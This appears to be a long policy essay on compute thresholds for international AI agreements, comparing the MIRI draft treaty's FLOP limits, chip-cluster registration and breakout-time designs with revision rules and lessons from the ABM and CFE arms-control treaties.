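An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so the two speed bans correspond to about 10,000 and 100,000 of these chips. The 10^25 entry is uncertain because Al Ramiah and colleagues mention that figure only as an example of a ceiling in other proposals, where crossing it leads to closer scrutiny rather than a ban. But Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so they may well have meant a ban.

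### Why the bans are a thousand times apart

The drafters disagree most about what a regulator could achieve below the ban threshold. Miotti's and Aguirre's plans require a licence for training runs of 10^25 operations or more, so a regulator could refuse a run that looked dangerous even if it was far below the ban at 10^27. Scher and colleagues think licences would offer little protection because nobody, including regulators, knows how to make a very advanced AI system safe. Their ban has to stop dangerous models largely by itself, so they set it much lower.

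Aguirre's limit covers all the computation behind a model's output, including running the model, while the limit in the MIRI draft covers only training.

The date of a proposal matters too. *Taking control* (2023), which Miotti co-wrote, recommended a ban at 10^24 operations, "around the size of ChatGPT". By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed that level, so a ban there would have forced developers to train smaller models than they already had. Miotti's later figure avoids such a reduction. Scher and colleagues accept one, citing the Washington Naval Treaty, under which navies scrapped ships that were already afloat.

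Better methods are expected to cut the operations needed to train a model to a given ability to about a third of the previous year's number each year. At that rate, a thousandfold difference between the thresholds of two bans equals a little over six years of progress. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* assumes that a treaty would take one or two years to come into effect. By then, a run of 10^24 operations would produce a model as capable as one that took 3 to 9 × 10^24 when the draft appeared.

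### The numbers in the MIRI draft

The draft starts as an agreement between the United States and China, which other countries could then join. Its authors call the numbers their best guesses. The main ones are these:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Anyone planning a run above 10^22 must report it beforehand and open the code and data to inspection. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both approve it in writing.
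- Nobody may use more than 10^23 operations on post-training (further training of a finished model). This limit is aimed at models that existed before the agreement.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a registered and monitored facility within 120 days.

The ban applies to training runs above 10^24 operations, slightly less than a third of the 3.3 × 10^24 used to train DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues chose this limit because they expect models trained below it with 2025 methods to be safe, with some margin in case the methods improve. They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

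The post-training limit exists because developers have already published the parameters of many powerful models. Although a treaty cannot recall those files, it can stop people from improving the models much further. The limit would not prevent small changes, such as removing a model's safety training, because they need far less computation.

Under the proposal, training runs below 10^22 operations need no approval, on the grounds that models of that size have been harmless so far and hobbyists would be unlikely to exceed the limit by accident. Between 10^22 and 10^24, inspectors would allow only approved training methods. They could also test the resulting models to see whether methods were improving despite the agreement.

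The chip limit follows from the training limits. An owner of unregistered chips could reach the monitored level of 10^22 operations within weeks, but would need years to reach the banned level of 10^24. Sixteen H100s, each running at 40 per cent of its full speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second and would reach the two levels in about 18 days and about five years. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they assume 50 per cent use and 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

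Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would have to register anything. A lower limit would cover more owners and be harder to enforce, though the proposal suggests that a limit of eight chips might eventually be necessary.

The definition of a cluster is meant to stop people from splitting a large one into unregistered pieces. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if their machines exchange more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work on the same job. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which scattered chips trained a model with about a hundredth of the data exchange previously needed. Such a run would still be illegal under the draft, but it would be harder for inspectors to detect.

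### An unknown danger level

The most basic objection to the 10^24 ban is that nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous model. MIRI concedes this and says the world would be gambling that 10^24 operations are too few to produce superintelligence. It compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake.

That is a good argument for a low number if the cliff exists, but it does little to show that the number should be 10^24 rather than 10^23 or 10^25. The argument also depends on how likely and how large the catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify the treaty, and many people who accept that figure might agree. Someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 would give more weight to the lost benefits.

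Better algorithms could also make any fixed number too high. The draft cites the transformer (the design behind today's language models), a single invention that cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. It would therefore restrict research on more efficient training as well as training itself. It describes such restrictions as normally a bad idea but presents them as the only option here. To enforce them, governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. The draft calls this feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but checking what those people are thinking about is still much harder than counting chips.

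### Hidden chips

The time a secret site would need to break a ban depends on its size. These figures again assume H100s at 40 per cent of full speed:

| Chips | Time to 10^22 | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 9.5 months |

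According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find sites of about 10,000 H100s or more, mainly because such sites need large cooling towers. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. A site that resembles a hospital in satellite images could therefore break the MIRI ban in a month. The 10,000-chip figure rests on one public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But a government that tried to conceal its sites might hide larger ones, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

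Koopmanschap and Barten are optimistic mainly because very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow every new one from the factory. Inspectors would then have to search only for chips sold before the agreement, though that is still a large task. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators would trace the owners of all but roughly a million of the about 20 million advanced AI chips.

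MIRI acknowledges that clusters just above 16 chips are probably too small to monitor reliably, but it gave this less weight than the danger of a high threshold. A ban on training above 10^27 FLOP would be much easier to verify, since 10,000 hidden chips would need eight years to exceed it. But the same chips could reach 10^26 FLOP in under ten months. This would matter a great deal if 10^26 FLOP is enough to train a dangerous model.

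### The cost to useful research

Scientists would lose some useful models under the draft. Evo 2, a biological model trained with about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, would exceed the limit. Meta's smallest Llama 3 model, trained with 7.2 × 10^23 operations, would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector.

Scher and colleagues reply that everyone could keep using existing models, including those above the limit. The treaty's technical body could also exempt medical technology, self-driving cars and safety testing. The US or Chinese government could veto an exemption, though, so a hospital's research project might depend on relations between the two countries. Biology is also difficult to exempt, because a model that helps design medicines may also help design weapons.

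### A cap set by breakout time

A rival design starts from the warning time governments want, as the limits on Iran's centrifuges did. Negotiators would decide how long a country should need to build a dangerous system, starting from the AI it is allowed to have, then choose limits on models and chips that leave that much time. The target in one version is two to three years, in the hope that the actual time would be at least one year.

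If training were the only obstacle, a country's breakout time in years would be the number of operations a dangerous model needs divided by the number the country's chips can perform in a year. If such a model needed 10^27 operations, a country with 100,000 H100s would have a breakout time of about nine and a half months. To extend that to three years, negotiators would have to limit the country to about 26,000 H100s.

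Unlike a single cap on training compute, a set of separate limits lets governments trade one limit against another. A country might keep more chips if it accepted a lower limit on its best model. American negotiators made a similar trade with Iran, accepting more centrifuges when it gave up most of its uranium.

The weakness of this calculation is its first number, the operations needed to train a dangerous model. The Iran calculation could start from 25 kilograms of uranium-235, but no comparable figure exists for AI. If the dangerous model in the example needed 10^26 operations instead of 10^27, the three years would shrink to under four months. Aiming for three years to be sure of one protects against a threefold error, which is small by the standards of AI forecasting.

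AI models can help to develop their successors, whereas a stock of enriched uranium does not make centrifuges spin faster. The later stages of AI development may therefore take much less time than the earlier ones. To guard against this, a government might have to ask companies to delete their newest models, which would be far harder to negotiate than a limit on future ones.

Breakout is also a problem for the MIRI draft, because it leaves existing data centres in place. A country must give a year's notice before leaving, and in that time the treaty's governing bodies may act to ensure that it does not keep the means to build superintelligence. But a country that broke the agreement without leaving might be able to start a forbidden run quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. They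 decided against requiring this because they wanted people to be able to keep using existing AI, and they rely instead on inspections and the threat of enforcement. The draft allows sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on a site that is developing superintelligence.

### Warning without a cap

Governments that will not accept a limit on training might still agree to disclose their training runs to each other. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare any training run above a set size in advance and let the other monitor it. Neither would have to stop training. Crossing the threshold would trigger duties, as it does under the European and Californian laws, but each country would owe them to its rival.

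Such a bargain makes sense if each government fears a surprise more than it values secrecy. Daley thinks this is most plausible when neither side expects a short lead to last. The strongest objection is that a government would lose by warning its rival if it expected the first superintelligence to give it a permanent advantage. Daley accepts this objection and says that verification cannot create a shared interest.

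Monitoring is also difficult because the records that show how large a training run was may also show how fast a country can assemble computing power and which sites do military work. A government that fears spying will hand over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement can then use that doubt to demand more access. Daley compares this with the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. He considers both numbers political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

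He proposes designing monitoring systems that reveal whether a training run was declared and as little else as possible, and having both countries test them before negotiating positions harden. He doubts this would remove the problem, and nobody has shown that the approach works against a determined state.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, offers countries a stronger incentive to take part. They could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their rules for large training runs. He treats 10^26 as a threshold for extra scrutiny that should rise over time, so that it affects only a few of the largest models. MIRI expects to have to lower its own thresholds if methods improve, because it wants to stay below a fixed level of danger.

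### What governments and companies have agreed

The agreements announced in September 2026 are closer to the warning model than to a cap. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments planned another exchange by November. The announced terms set no limit on training and no threshold above which a training run must be declared.

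Four days later Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and none of these commitments depends on a numerical threshold.

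Trump explained the lack of limits the day after the announcement with China, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. Scher and colleagues had judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Unlike outside evaluation, which can start without a common threshold, coordinating the speed of development requires a way to measure it. In November, Jakub Pachocki suggested pretraining loss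 as the measure, but Anthropic's reply shows that even two companies in favour of slowing down had not agreed on a unit.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) proposes a series of steps toward its treaty. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and begin tracking chips domestically. They would then open secure channels between officials and give each other advance notice of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. Advance notice would be the first step to require a numerical threshold, because the two governments would have to agree on which runs count as major.

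## How an agreed number is changed

If the United States and China agreed on a numerical threshold for major AI training runs, it would probably be out of date within a few years. The agreement's revision rule would then determine who could change the number and who could block a change.

### Who can block a change

The main revision rules give the power to block to different people:

| Revision rule | Example | Who can block a change | What a party risks by signing |
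|---|---|---|---|
| Renegotiation | The missile technology regime's annex | Any party | Being stuck with a number that no longer suits it |
| Standing commission | The commission under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Any member, and often a legislature at home | Long disputes over what counts as a mere clarification |
| Power given to an official | The US Commerce Department's flight-time cut-off for drones | Only the official's superiors, a legislature or a court | A new number that it had no say in |
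| Automatic formula | The dollar threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have risen with inflation | Nobody, unless legislators or the parties rewrite the formula | A formula that tracks the wrong thing |
| Line relative to the leader | Germany's 35 per cent of British naval tonnage | Nobody, though the leader moves the line by its own choices | Giving a rival control over its obligations |
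| Expiry date | New START | Nobody can stop the expiry, and any party can refuse a renewal | Losing the whole agreement |

Some agreements add an escape clause, such as the escalator clause in the naval treaties, that lets a party exceed a limit for a stated reason without ending the agreement. Parties will invoke the clause for convenience if it is too easy to use, but if it is too hard, some states will refuse to sign and others will break the limit when keeping it becomes burdensome.

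In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos built a mathematical model of the trade-off between commitment and flexibility. In the model, states know that an agreement will benefit them, but they can learn how it divides the gains only from experience. For example, an agreement might be worth 10 points a year to two states together, while each would get 3 points without it. The split could be 9 to 1 in either direction. Each state can expect 5 points on average, but a cautious one may refuse to risk getting 1 point forever. If the agreement lasts five years and the parties then divide the gains again, the most a state can lose is 2 points a year for five years.

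Renegotiation takes time and effort, and it is less useful when outcomes vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement. Koremenos calls this variation noise because it makes learning how well the agreement is working harder. Her main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had an initial term of 25 years. Its parties made it permanent in 1995.

Koremenos later tested the idea on a random sample of international agreements in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*. She found that states used limited durations more often when they were more uncertain and more averse to risk, and less often when these were more burdensome. This is good evidence about what negotiators choose, but much weaker evidence that agreements with end dates last longer or restrain states better.

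### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972, together with the freeze on launchers. The treaty limited defences against long-range missiles, because if one country had built a nationwide defence, the other would have built more missiles to overwhelm it. Each country could defend two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each.

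The treaty had no end date, but the parties had to review it jointly every five years. A standing commission discussed compliance and possible amendments. Both governments had to approve any amendment. Either government could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests".

The first amendment to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was easy to agree on. In a protocol signed in July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union each gave up one of its two permitted sites, which cut the number of interceptors each was allowed from 200 to 100. Neither had to abandon anything it was building, since the Soviet Union was defending Moscow and the United States a missile field in North Dakota. Each could also switch once to the other kind of site. Even so, the protocol took almost 23 months to enter into force after it was signed.

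The next revision concerned a number missing from the treaty, which covered defences against "strategic" missiles but never defined the word. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that the launcher freeze had included a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres, so any missile that flew farther could count as strategic. By the 1990s China had a regional missile that could fly 3,500 kilometres. The United States wanted to build defences against such missiles, but by the old standard the treaty might have covered those defences.

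The negotiators looked for a line based on speed. A missile needs to reach roughly 3.5 kilometres a second to fly 1,400 kilometres, 5 to fly 3,500 and 7 to fly 10,000. In the talks that began in late 1993, the United States proposed that an interceptor should count as strategic only if it had demonstrated that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometres a second. Russia wanted to lower that limit to 3 and apply it to any interceptor capable of destroying such a target, whether or not it had been tested. Russia also wanted to treat any interceptor that itself flew faster than 3 kilometres a second as strategic. This limit on interceptor speed would not have covered the American army's new interceptor, at about 2.8 kilometres a second, but would have covered the navy's planned ones, at 4 to 4.8.

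At almost the same time, the United States was insisting that China's M-11 missile be counted by its inherent capability, though it preferred demonstrated capability for its own interceptors. Each government seems to have chosen the counting rule that suited its own weapons.

The agreements of September 1997 kept both speeds but used them differently. Russia's figure of 3 kilometres a second became a cut-off between two sets of rules instead of a ceiling. An interceptor no faster than that was outside the treaty, provided nobody tested it against a target faster than 5 kilometres a second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. Faster interceptors had to meet the same test limits and could not be based in space, and each government would judge for itself whether they complied with the treaty.

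These agreements never took effect, and the main obstacle was in Washington. Bill Clinton's administration at first said the talks would clarify the treaty, which would not have needed the Senate's consent. Many members of Congress disagreed, some because they wanted a chance to attack the whole treaty. The administration agreed to seek consent in 1997, when it needed the Senate's approval for a change to another arms treaty. It then held the agreements back until Russia ratified START II. Russia approved START II and the 1997 agreements in early 2000, according to the Arms Control Association, but Clinton never sent the agreements to the Senate.

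By then Washington wanted a much larger change, one that would allow a defence of the whole country. Podvig (2000), in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*, describes Moscow's official position that any attempt to modify the treaty would destroy the foundations of nuclear arms control. He also shows that Russia's attitude had changed several times, so the refusal may have been partly a bargaining position. An amendment would have required the approval of both governments and both legislatures, but either government could withdraw alone with six months' notice. George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended the following June.

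By 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against long-range missiles, less than half the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's ceiling of 100. The obstacle to this deployment had been the treaty's ban on a national defence and its restriction on where interceptors could be placed, so a higher ceiling would not have saved the treaty.

### The conventional forces treaty

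The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) had more parties that could veto a change. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed it in November 1990. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty and the Adapted CFE*, the treaty allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 heavy artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. It set lower limits for ground weapons on the northern and southern flanks to prevent either alliance from massing forces there.

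Within about a year the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had dissolved. Russia inherited part of the Soviet allowance, and from 1993 it complained that the flank limits left it too few weapons for the North Caucasus. It went to war there, in Chechnya, in 1994. When the limits took full effect in November 1995, Russia met its national totals but exceeded its flank limits. Diplomats and analysts told the Los Angeles Times (*Allies Alter Treaty to Save It, Letting Russia Keep More Tanks*) that strict enforcement might have destroyed the treaty.

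In May 1996 the parties agreed to keep the flank numbers and redraw the map. They moved some Russian and Ukrainian territory out of the flank zone, so that the old limits applied to a smaller area. Walkling, in *CFE 'Flank' Accord Enters into Force; Senate Warns Russia on Deployments*, gives Russia's limits before and after:

| Russia's limit | Tanks | Armoured vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
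| Original zone, as first agreed | 1,300 | 1,380 | 1,680 |
| Original zone, from May 1996 | 1,897 | 4,397 | 2,422 |
| Original zone, from May 1999 | 1,800 | 3,700 | 2,400 |
| Smaller zone, from May 1999 | 1,300 | 1,380 | 1,680 |

The 1997 flank agreement let Russia keep 2.7 times as many armoured vehicles in the area that the CFE Treaty's flank zone had originally covered. The zone's numerical limits had not changed, as the State Department accurately told the Senate in *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty* (U.S. Senate, 1997), but the zone no longer covered the same area.

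All 30 parties had to approve the change by 15 May 1997, or it would go back for review. The US Senate consented on 14 May. In return, it demanded assurances that Russia could not station forces in neighbouring countries without their consent. It also required Clinton to submit to the Senate any agreement that added parties to a separate treaty, the ABM Treaty.

A larger revision followed in 1999. The adapted treaty replaced the limits on the two alliances with ceilings for each country and each territory. A territory could exceed its ceiling by up to 153 tanks, 241 armoured vehicles and 140 artillery pieces for exercises and temporary deployments. In exceptional circumstances, most territories could exceed their ceilings by up to three times those numbers.

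Again, all 30 states had to ratify. The NATO members refused to do so unless Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised when it signed. Only Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine ratified, and Ukraine never completed the formalities. The old treaty therefore stayed in force, with limits for two alliances, one of which no longer existed. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia joined NATO in 2004 with no limits, because the old treaty had no procedure for admitting them.

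Russia stopped implementing the CFE Treaty in December 2007, although the text allowed withdrawal but not suspension. The United States stopped sharing data with Russia in 2011. Russia formally left on 7 November 2023. Sullivan (2023, *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension*) announced that the United States would suspend its own obligations a month later, citing Russia's withdrawal and its war in Ukraine as a "fundamental change of circumstances". Giveh and Kimball (2023, *NATO Allies Suspend Participation in CFE Treaty*) report that all the NATO allies supported the decision.

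In January 2007 the NATO parties held about 60 per cent of the weapons the treaty allowed them, and Russia about 82 per cent, so the overall totals were not the problem. NATO's refusal to ratify the adapted treaty gave Russia a grievance over the Baltic states and may have cost the alliance years of inspections. But NATO's demand that Russia withdraw its troops had a basis in the adapted treaty, which required a host country's consent to foreign forces. Russia had troops in two countries that wanted them out. The earlier flank revision had succeeded mainly because it legalised much of what Russia was already doing.

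### Officials and AI thresholds

Lawmakers can avoid these vetoes inside their own jurisdiction by letting an official change the number. The European Union's AI Act lets the Commission amend the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations to reflect changes such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this by a delegated act, a measure that it writes itself under authority from the legislature. Developers cannot block the change, but the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, each have three months to veto it and can extend that by three more. Either can also revoke the Commission's power.

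The Commission does not appear to have used this power. A law firm's comparison on Mondaq still gave the European threshold as 10^25 in July 2026, so no proposed change had become law by then. The Commission may feel little urgency because it can already designate individual dangerous models below the threshold.

California considered a similar power and dropped it. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covered, but not extend it to less wealthy developers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of this power among the changes made to answer the bill's opponents. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Its first report is due by 1 January 2027.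 Only the legislature can act on the advice, which protects companies from sudden changes and gives opponents of any update a whole legislative process in which to stop it.

In 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for frontier models. According to Mondaq, the order sets no compute threshold and leaves the director of the National Security Agency to determine which models are covered. The agency could use secret intelligence about what models can do, but a company planning a training run cannot tell from the order whether its model will be covered. That uncertainty would be a serious problem if Congress attached penalties to the same definition, though it matters little while participation is voluntary.

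### How far a fixed line drifts

Suppose that training a model with a certain dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today, and that better methods cut the requirement to a third each year. It falls to 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. A model with that ability could then fall below a 10^26 threshold by a factor of 27, and it would also fall below the European threshold of 10^25.

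Published estimates of the rate vary. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated eight months, with a plausible range of about 5 to 14. The results for an ability that starts at 10^26 are:

| Time for the compute needed to halve | Needed after three years | Time until it falls below 10^25 |
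|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 9 months | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.5 years |
| 8 months | 4.4 × 10^24 | 2.2 years |
| 7.6 months (a third each year) | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 5 months | 6.8 × 10^23 | 1.4 years |

After three years, the highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of about 25. These rates are also averages over many models and methods, so they may not hold for a particular ability.

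Growing training runs have the opposite effect, because they push more models over the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* reports that the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024. At fourfold growth, a developer whose largest run takes 10^24 operations reaches 10^26 in a little over three years. Mondaq describes only a handful of models above 10^26 in mid-2026 and cites a projection of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 45 to 148 by the end of 2028.

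Such forecasts assume that training runs keep growing. Anthropic has said that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 operations, which suggests that the forecasts may be too high, at least for companies that have shifted their effort to better methods.

The two trends do not cancel out, because a fixed threshold can miss a dangerous model built efficiently while covering a growing number of ordinary models built with a lot of compute. The missed model is a reason to lower the threshold, and the burden on ordinary developers is a reason to raise it. An official with the power to change the number would still have to decide which problem the law is meant to solve.

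### Lines that move by themselves

A formula could lower the threshold to a third of its previous value each year without a vote. SB 1047 could have tied its dollar threshold to inflation because governments publish price indexes, but no agency publishes an accepted index of algorithmic efficiency. If the formula made this cut each year but the compute needed for a given capability halved only every 14 months, the threshold would be 4.5 times too low after three years. It would also cover many more developers each year, most of them building models that had once been at the frontier.

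A threshold set relative to the leading systems keeps the number of regulated models steady. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and forecast that it would capture about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. The drawback is that the threshold rises with the largest runs. If those runs grow fourfold a year and methods improve threefold a year, then after three years the threshold is 64 times as high and each operation achieves 27 times as much. A model just under the threshold would then be equivalent to one trained with first-year methods using 1,728 times as much computation as the original threshold.

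Such a rule also lets the leading developer change everyone else's duties. The developer could free most of its rivals from regulation by training one enormous model, much as British shipbuilding raised Germany's naval allowance. If it kept the size of its largest training run secret, nobody else could tell what the threshold was.

If a threshold has an expiry date, legislators do not have to predict the rate of progress when they set it. On Koremenos's reasoning, great uncertainty about AI favours short terms, but noisy outcomes make short terms less useful. If two years pass without a disaster, legislators will find it hard to tell whether the threshold helped or the models were never dangerous. Expiry also makes it easier for companies to weaken a law, because they need a majority to amend a permanent law but only have to prevent a majority from renewing one that expires.

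## Whether fixed numbers calm or sharpen competition

Supporters of numerical limits usually say that they stabilise a rivalry. The word has at least three meanings:

- Neither side gains much by striking first in a crisis.
- Both sides build up their forces more slowly.
- Each side knows roughly what the other will have in a few years, so there are fewer surprises.

A fixed limit can make competition more predictable but also more dangerous. Under the 1972 freeze on missile launchers, the United States and the Soviet Union each knew how many silos they would face for five years. But both could still put multiple warheads on their missiles, which made a first strike more attractive.

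Governments also sign limits for reasons other than stability. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists disarmament and advantage as further purposes, and argues that policymakers have usually pursued several at once. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, thinks that the search for stability alone cannot explain the Cold War negotiations, because Washington and Moscow also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. A limit that fails to slow a race may therefore still give its signatories much of what they wanted.

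### How a ceiling could reduce arming

The argument that a ceiling calms a rivalry has four steps:

1. A government that cannot see its rival's plans arms against the worst case it finds plausible.
2. A ceiling on the rival's forces lowers that worst case.
3. Checks make the lower figure believable.
4. Each government therefore needs less, and so does the rival that was arming against it.

Suppose two countries each expect the other to have about 1,000 missiles in five years but cannot rule out 2,000. If both build enough to match the worst case, each builds 2,000 and confirms the other's fear. Now suppose they agree on a ceiling of 1,200, which satellites can check to within 5 per cent. The worst case falls to 1,260, so each country needs 740 fewer missiles to match it.

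The fourth step is probably the weakest, because governments also arm for reasons that have little to do with the rival's total. In the late 1950s American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. By September 1961 satellite photographs had brought the estimate down to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The air force and many in Congress wanted a large force whatever the Soviet total was, and learning the same number from a treaty might not have changed their minds.

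### When restraint pays

Even a government that prefers mutual restraint may do better by cheating on it. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a side that builds alone gets 4 points a year instead of 3 until the other side notices and starts building too, after which the cheater gets 1.

Points in the distant future count for less, because governments are impatient and the agreement may collapse anyway. Let d be the weight of next year's points compared with this year's, G the yearly gain from undetected cheating, C the yearly loss afterwards and L the number of years before the rival notices and responds. Restraint pays if

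G × (1 − d^L) ≤ C × d^L.

With a gain of 1, a loss of 2 and a weight of 0.9, a cheater who escapes notice for five years gains about 4.1 points in present value and then loses about 11.8. The longest delay that the agreement can survive depends heavily on the other numbers:

| Yearly gain while undetected | Yearly loss afterwards | Weight of next year | Longest delay, in whole years |
|---|---|---|---|
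| 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.5 | None |

A ceiling does not change any of these payoffs by being written down. It helps by settling what counts as cheating.

The condition also assumes that the injured party will respond. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically "loath to call out and seriously act upon" breaches because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The argument has some merit. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of land-based missiles, but did not leave the treaty until 2019. However, Washington has also made a public accusation on evidence that turned out to be weak, in the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit.

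The other assumption is that there will be later years in which to punish a cheater. If the forbidden weapon is decisive, the cheater may win before the punishment starts. Daley similarly argues that a government gets no warning if it learns of a forbidden AI training run only after the model exists and somebody has copied it. He therefore wants monitoring during training, with a quick procedure for challenging a suspicious run.

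### Why agreed numbers are often round

Two rivals may both prefer any ceiling between 1,000 and 2,000 to no ceiling and still fail to settle on one. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling offered an explanation of how people solve such problems. He asked people in Connecticut where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. A focal point is an answer that stands out like these, so each person expects the other to expect it.

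A number that stands out also helps a party to stop conceding in a negotiation. A delegate who has insisted on an equal split and then gives up 2 per cent cannot easily explain why the next 2 per cent is different. Equality, zero, round numbers and existing holdings all stand out. The prominence of existing holdings helps to explain why Hughes's plan to stop at existing strength worked in 1921. In AI law, 10^25 and 10^26 operations are easier to defend as stopping places than 4 × 10^25 would be.

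Negotiators' reliance on obvious numbers is a tendency at most. New START's limit of 1,550 warheads came from bargaining within a range of 1,500 to 1,675 that the two presidents had announced in 2009, and engineers calculated much of the limit on Iran's centrifuges. Governments with large technical staffs and months to talk need an obvious number less than two strangers trying to meet in New York without communicating. Legislators who consider only powers of ten may also have to choose between a threshold several times too low and one several times too high.

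In *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990), George Downs and David Rocke examined what happens when states have no negotiated number. In tacit bargaining, a state tries to influence its rival through its own conduct, such as cutting its forces and waiting to see whether the rival does the same. But neither side sees the other's forces clearly. If an intelligence service can estimate a rival's spending only to within 10 per cent, it will probably miss a cut of 5 per cent, and the government that made the cut will conclude that its restraint went unanswered. That government may then start building again, which the rival does notice. With an announced limit, each side at least knows what to look for.

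Unwritten restraint can also end by accident. Lamberth and Scharre describe how Germany and Britain avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War until August 1940, when German bombers went off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, which ended the restraint. Lamberth and Scharre find that in wartime states have generally kept complete bans better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, which favours zero as a limit. They add that the Cold War treaties worked despite complicated rules, but those treaties had only two parties and applied in peacetime.

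### How a limit can make competition worse

Critics most often object that a limit moves competition somewhere else. In the simplest case, this channelling happens because the limited item has substitutes. Suppose a navy wants to spend 60 on battleships and 40 on everything else, and a treaty cuts battleship spending to 40. If cruisers can do much of the same work, the navy may move 15 of the 20 it saved into cruisers, and total spending falls by only 5. The treaty cruisers of the 1920s and the multiple warheads of the 1970s are the classic cases, and the chips Nvidia designed to fit American export rules are a recent one.

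The same example provides a partial answer. The navy could have bought those cruisers before the treaty but preferred battleships, so the 15 now buys less of what it wanted. Channelling should therefore leave each side somewhat weaker than an open race would, though at nearly the same cost. This does not hold if the substitute is a new invention that proves better than the original, as multiple warheads did.

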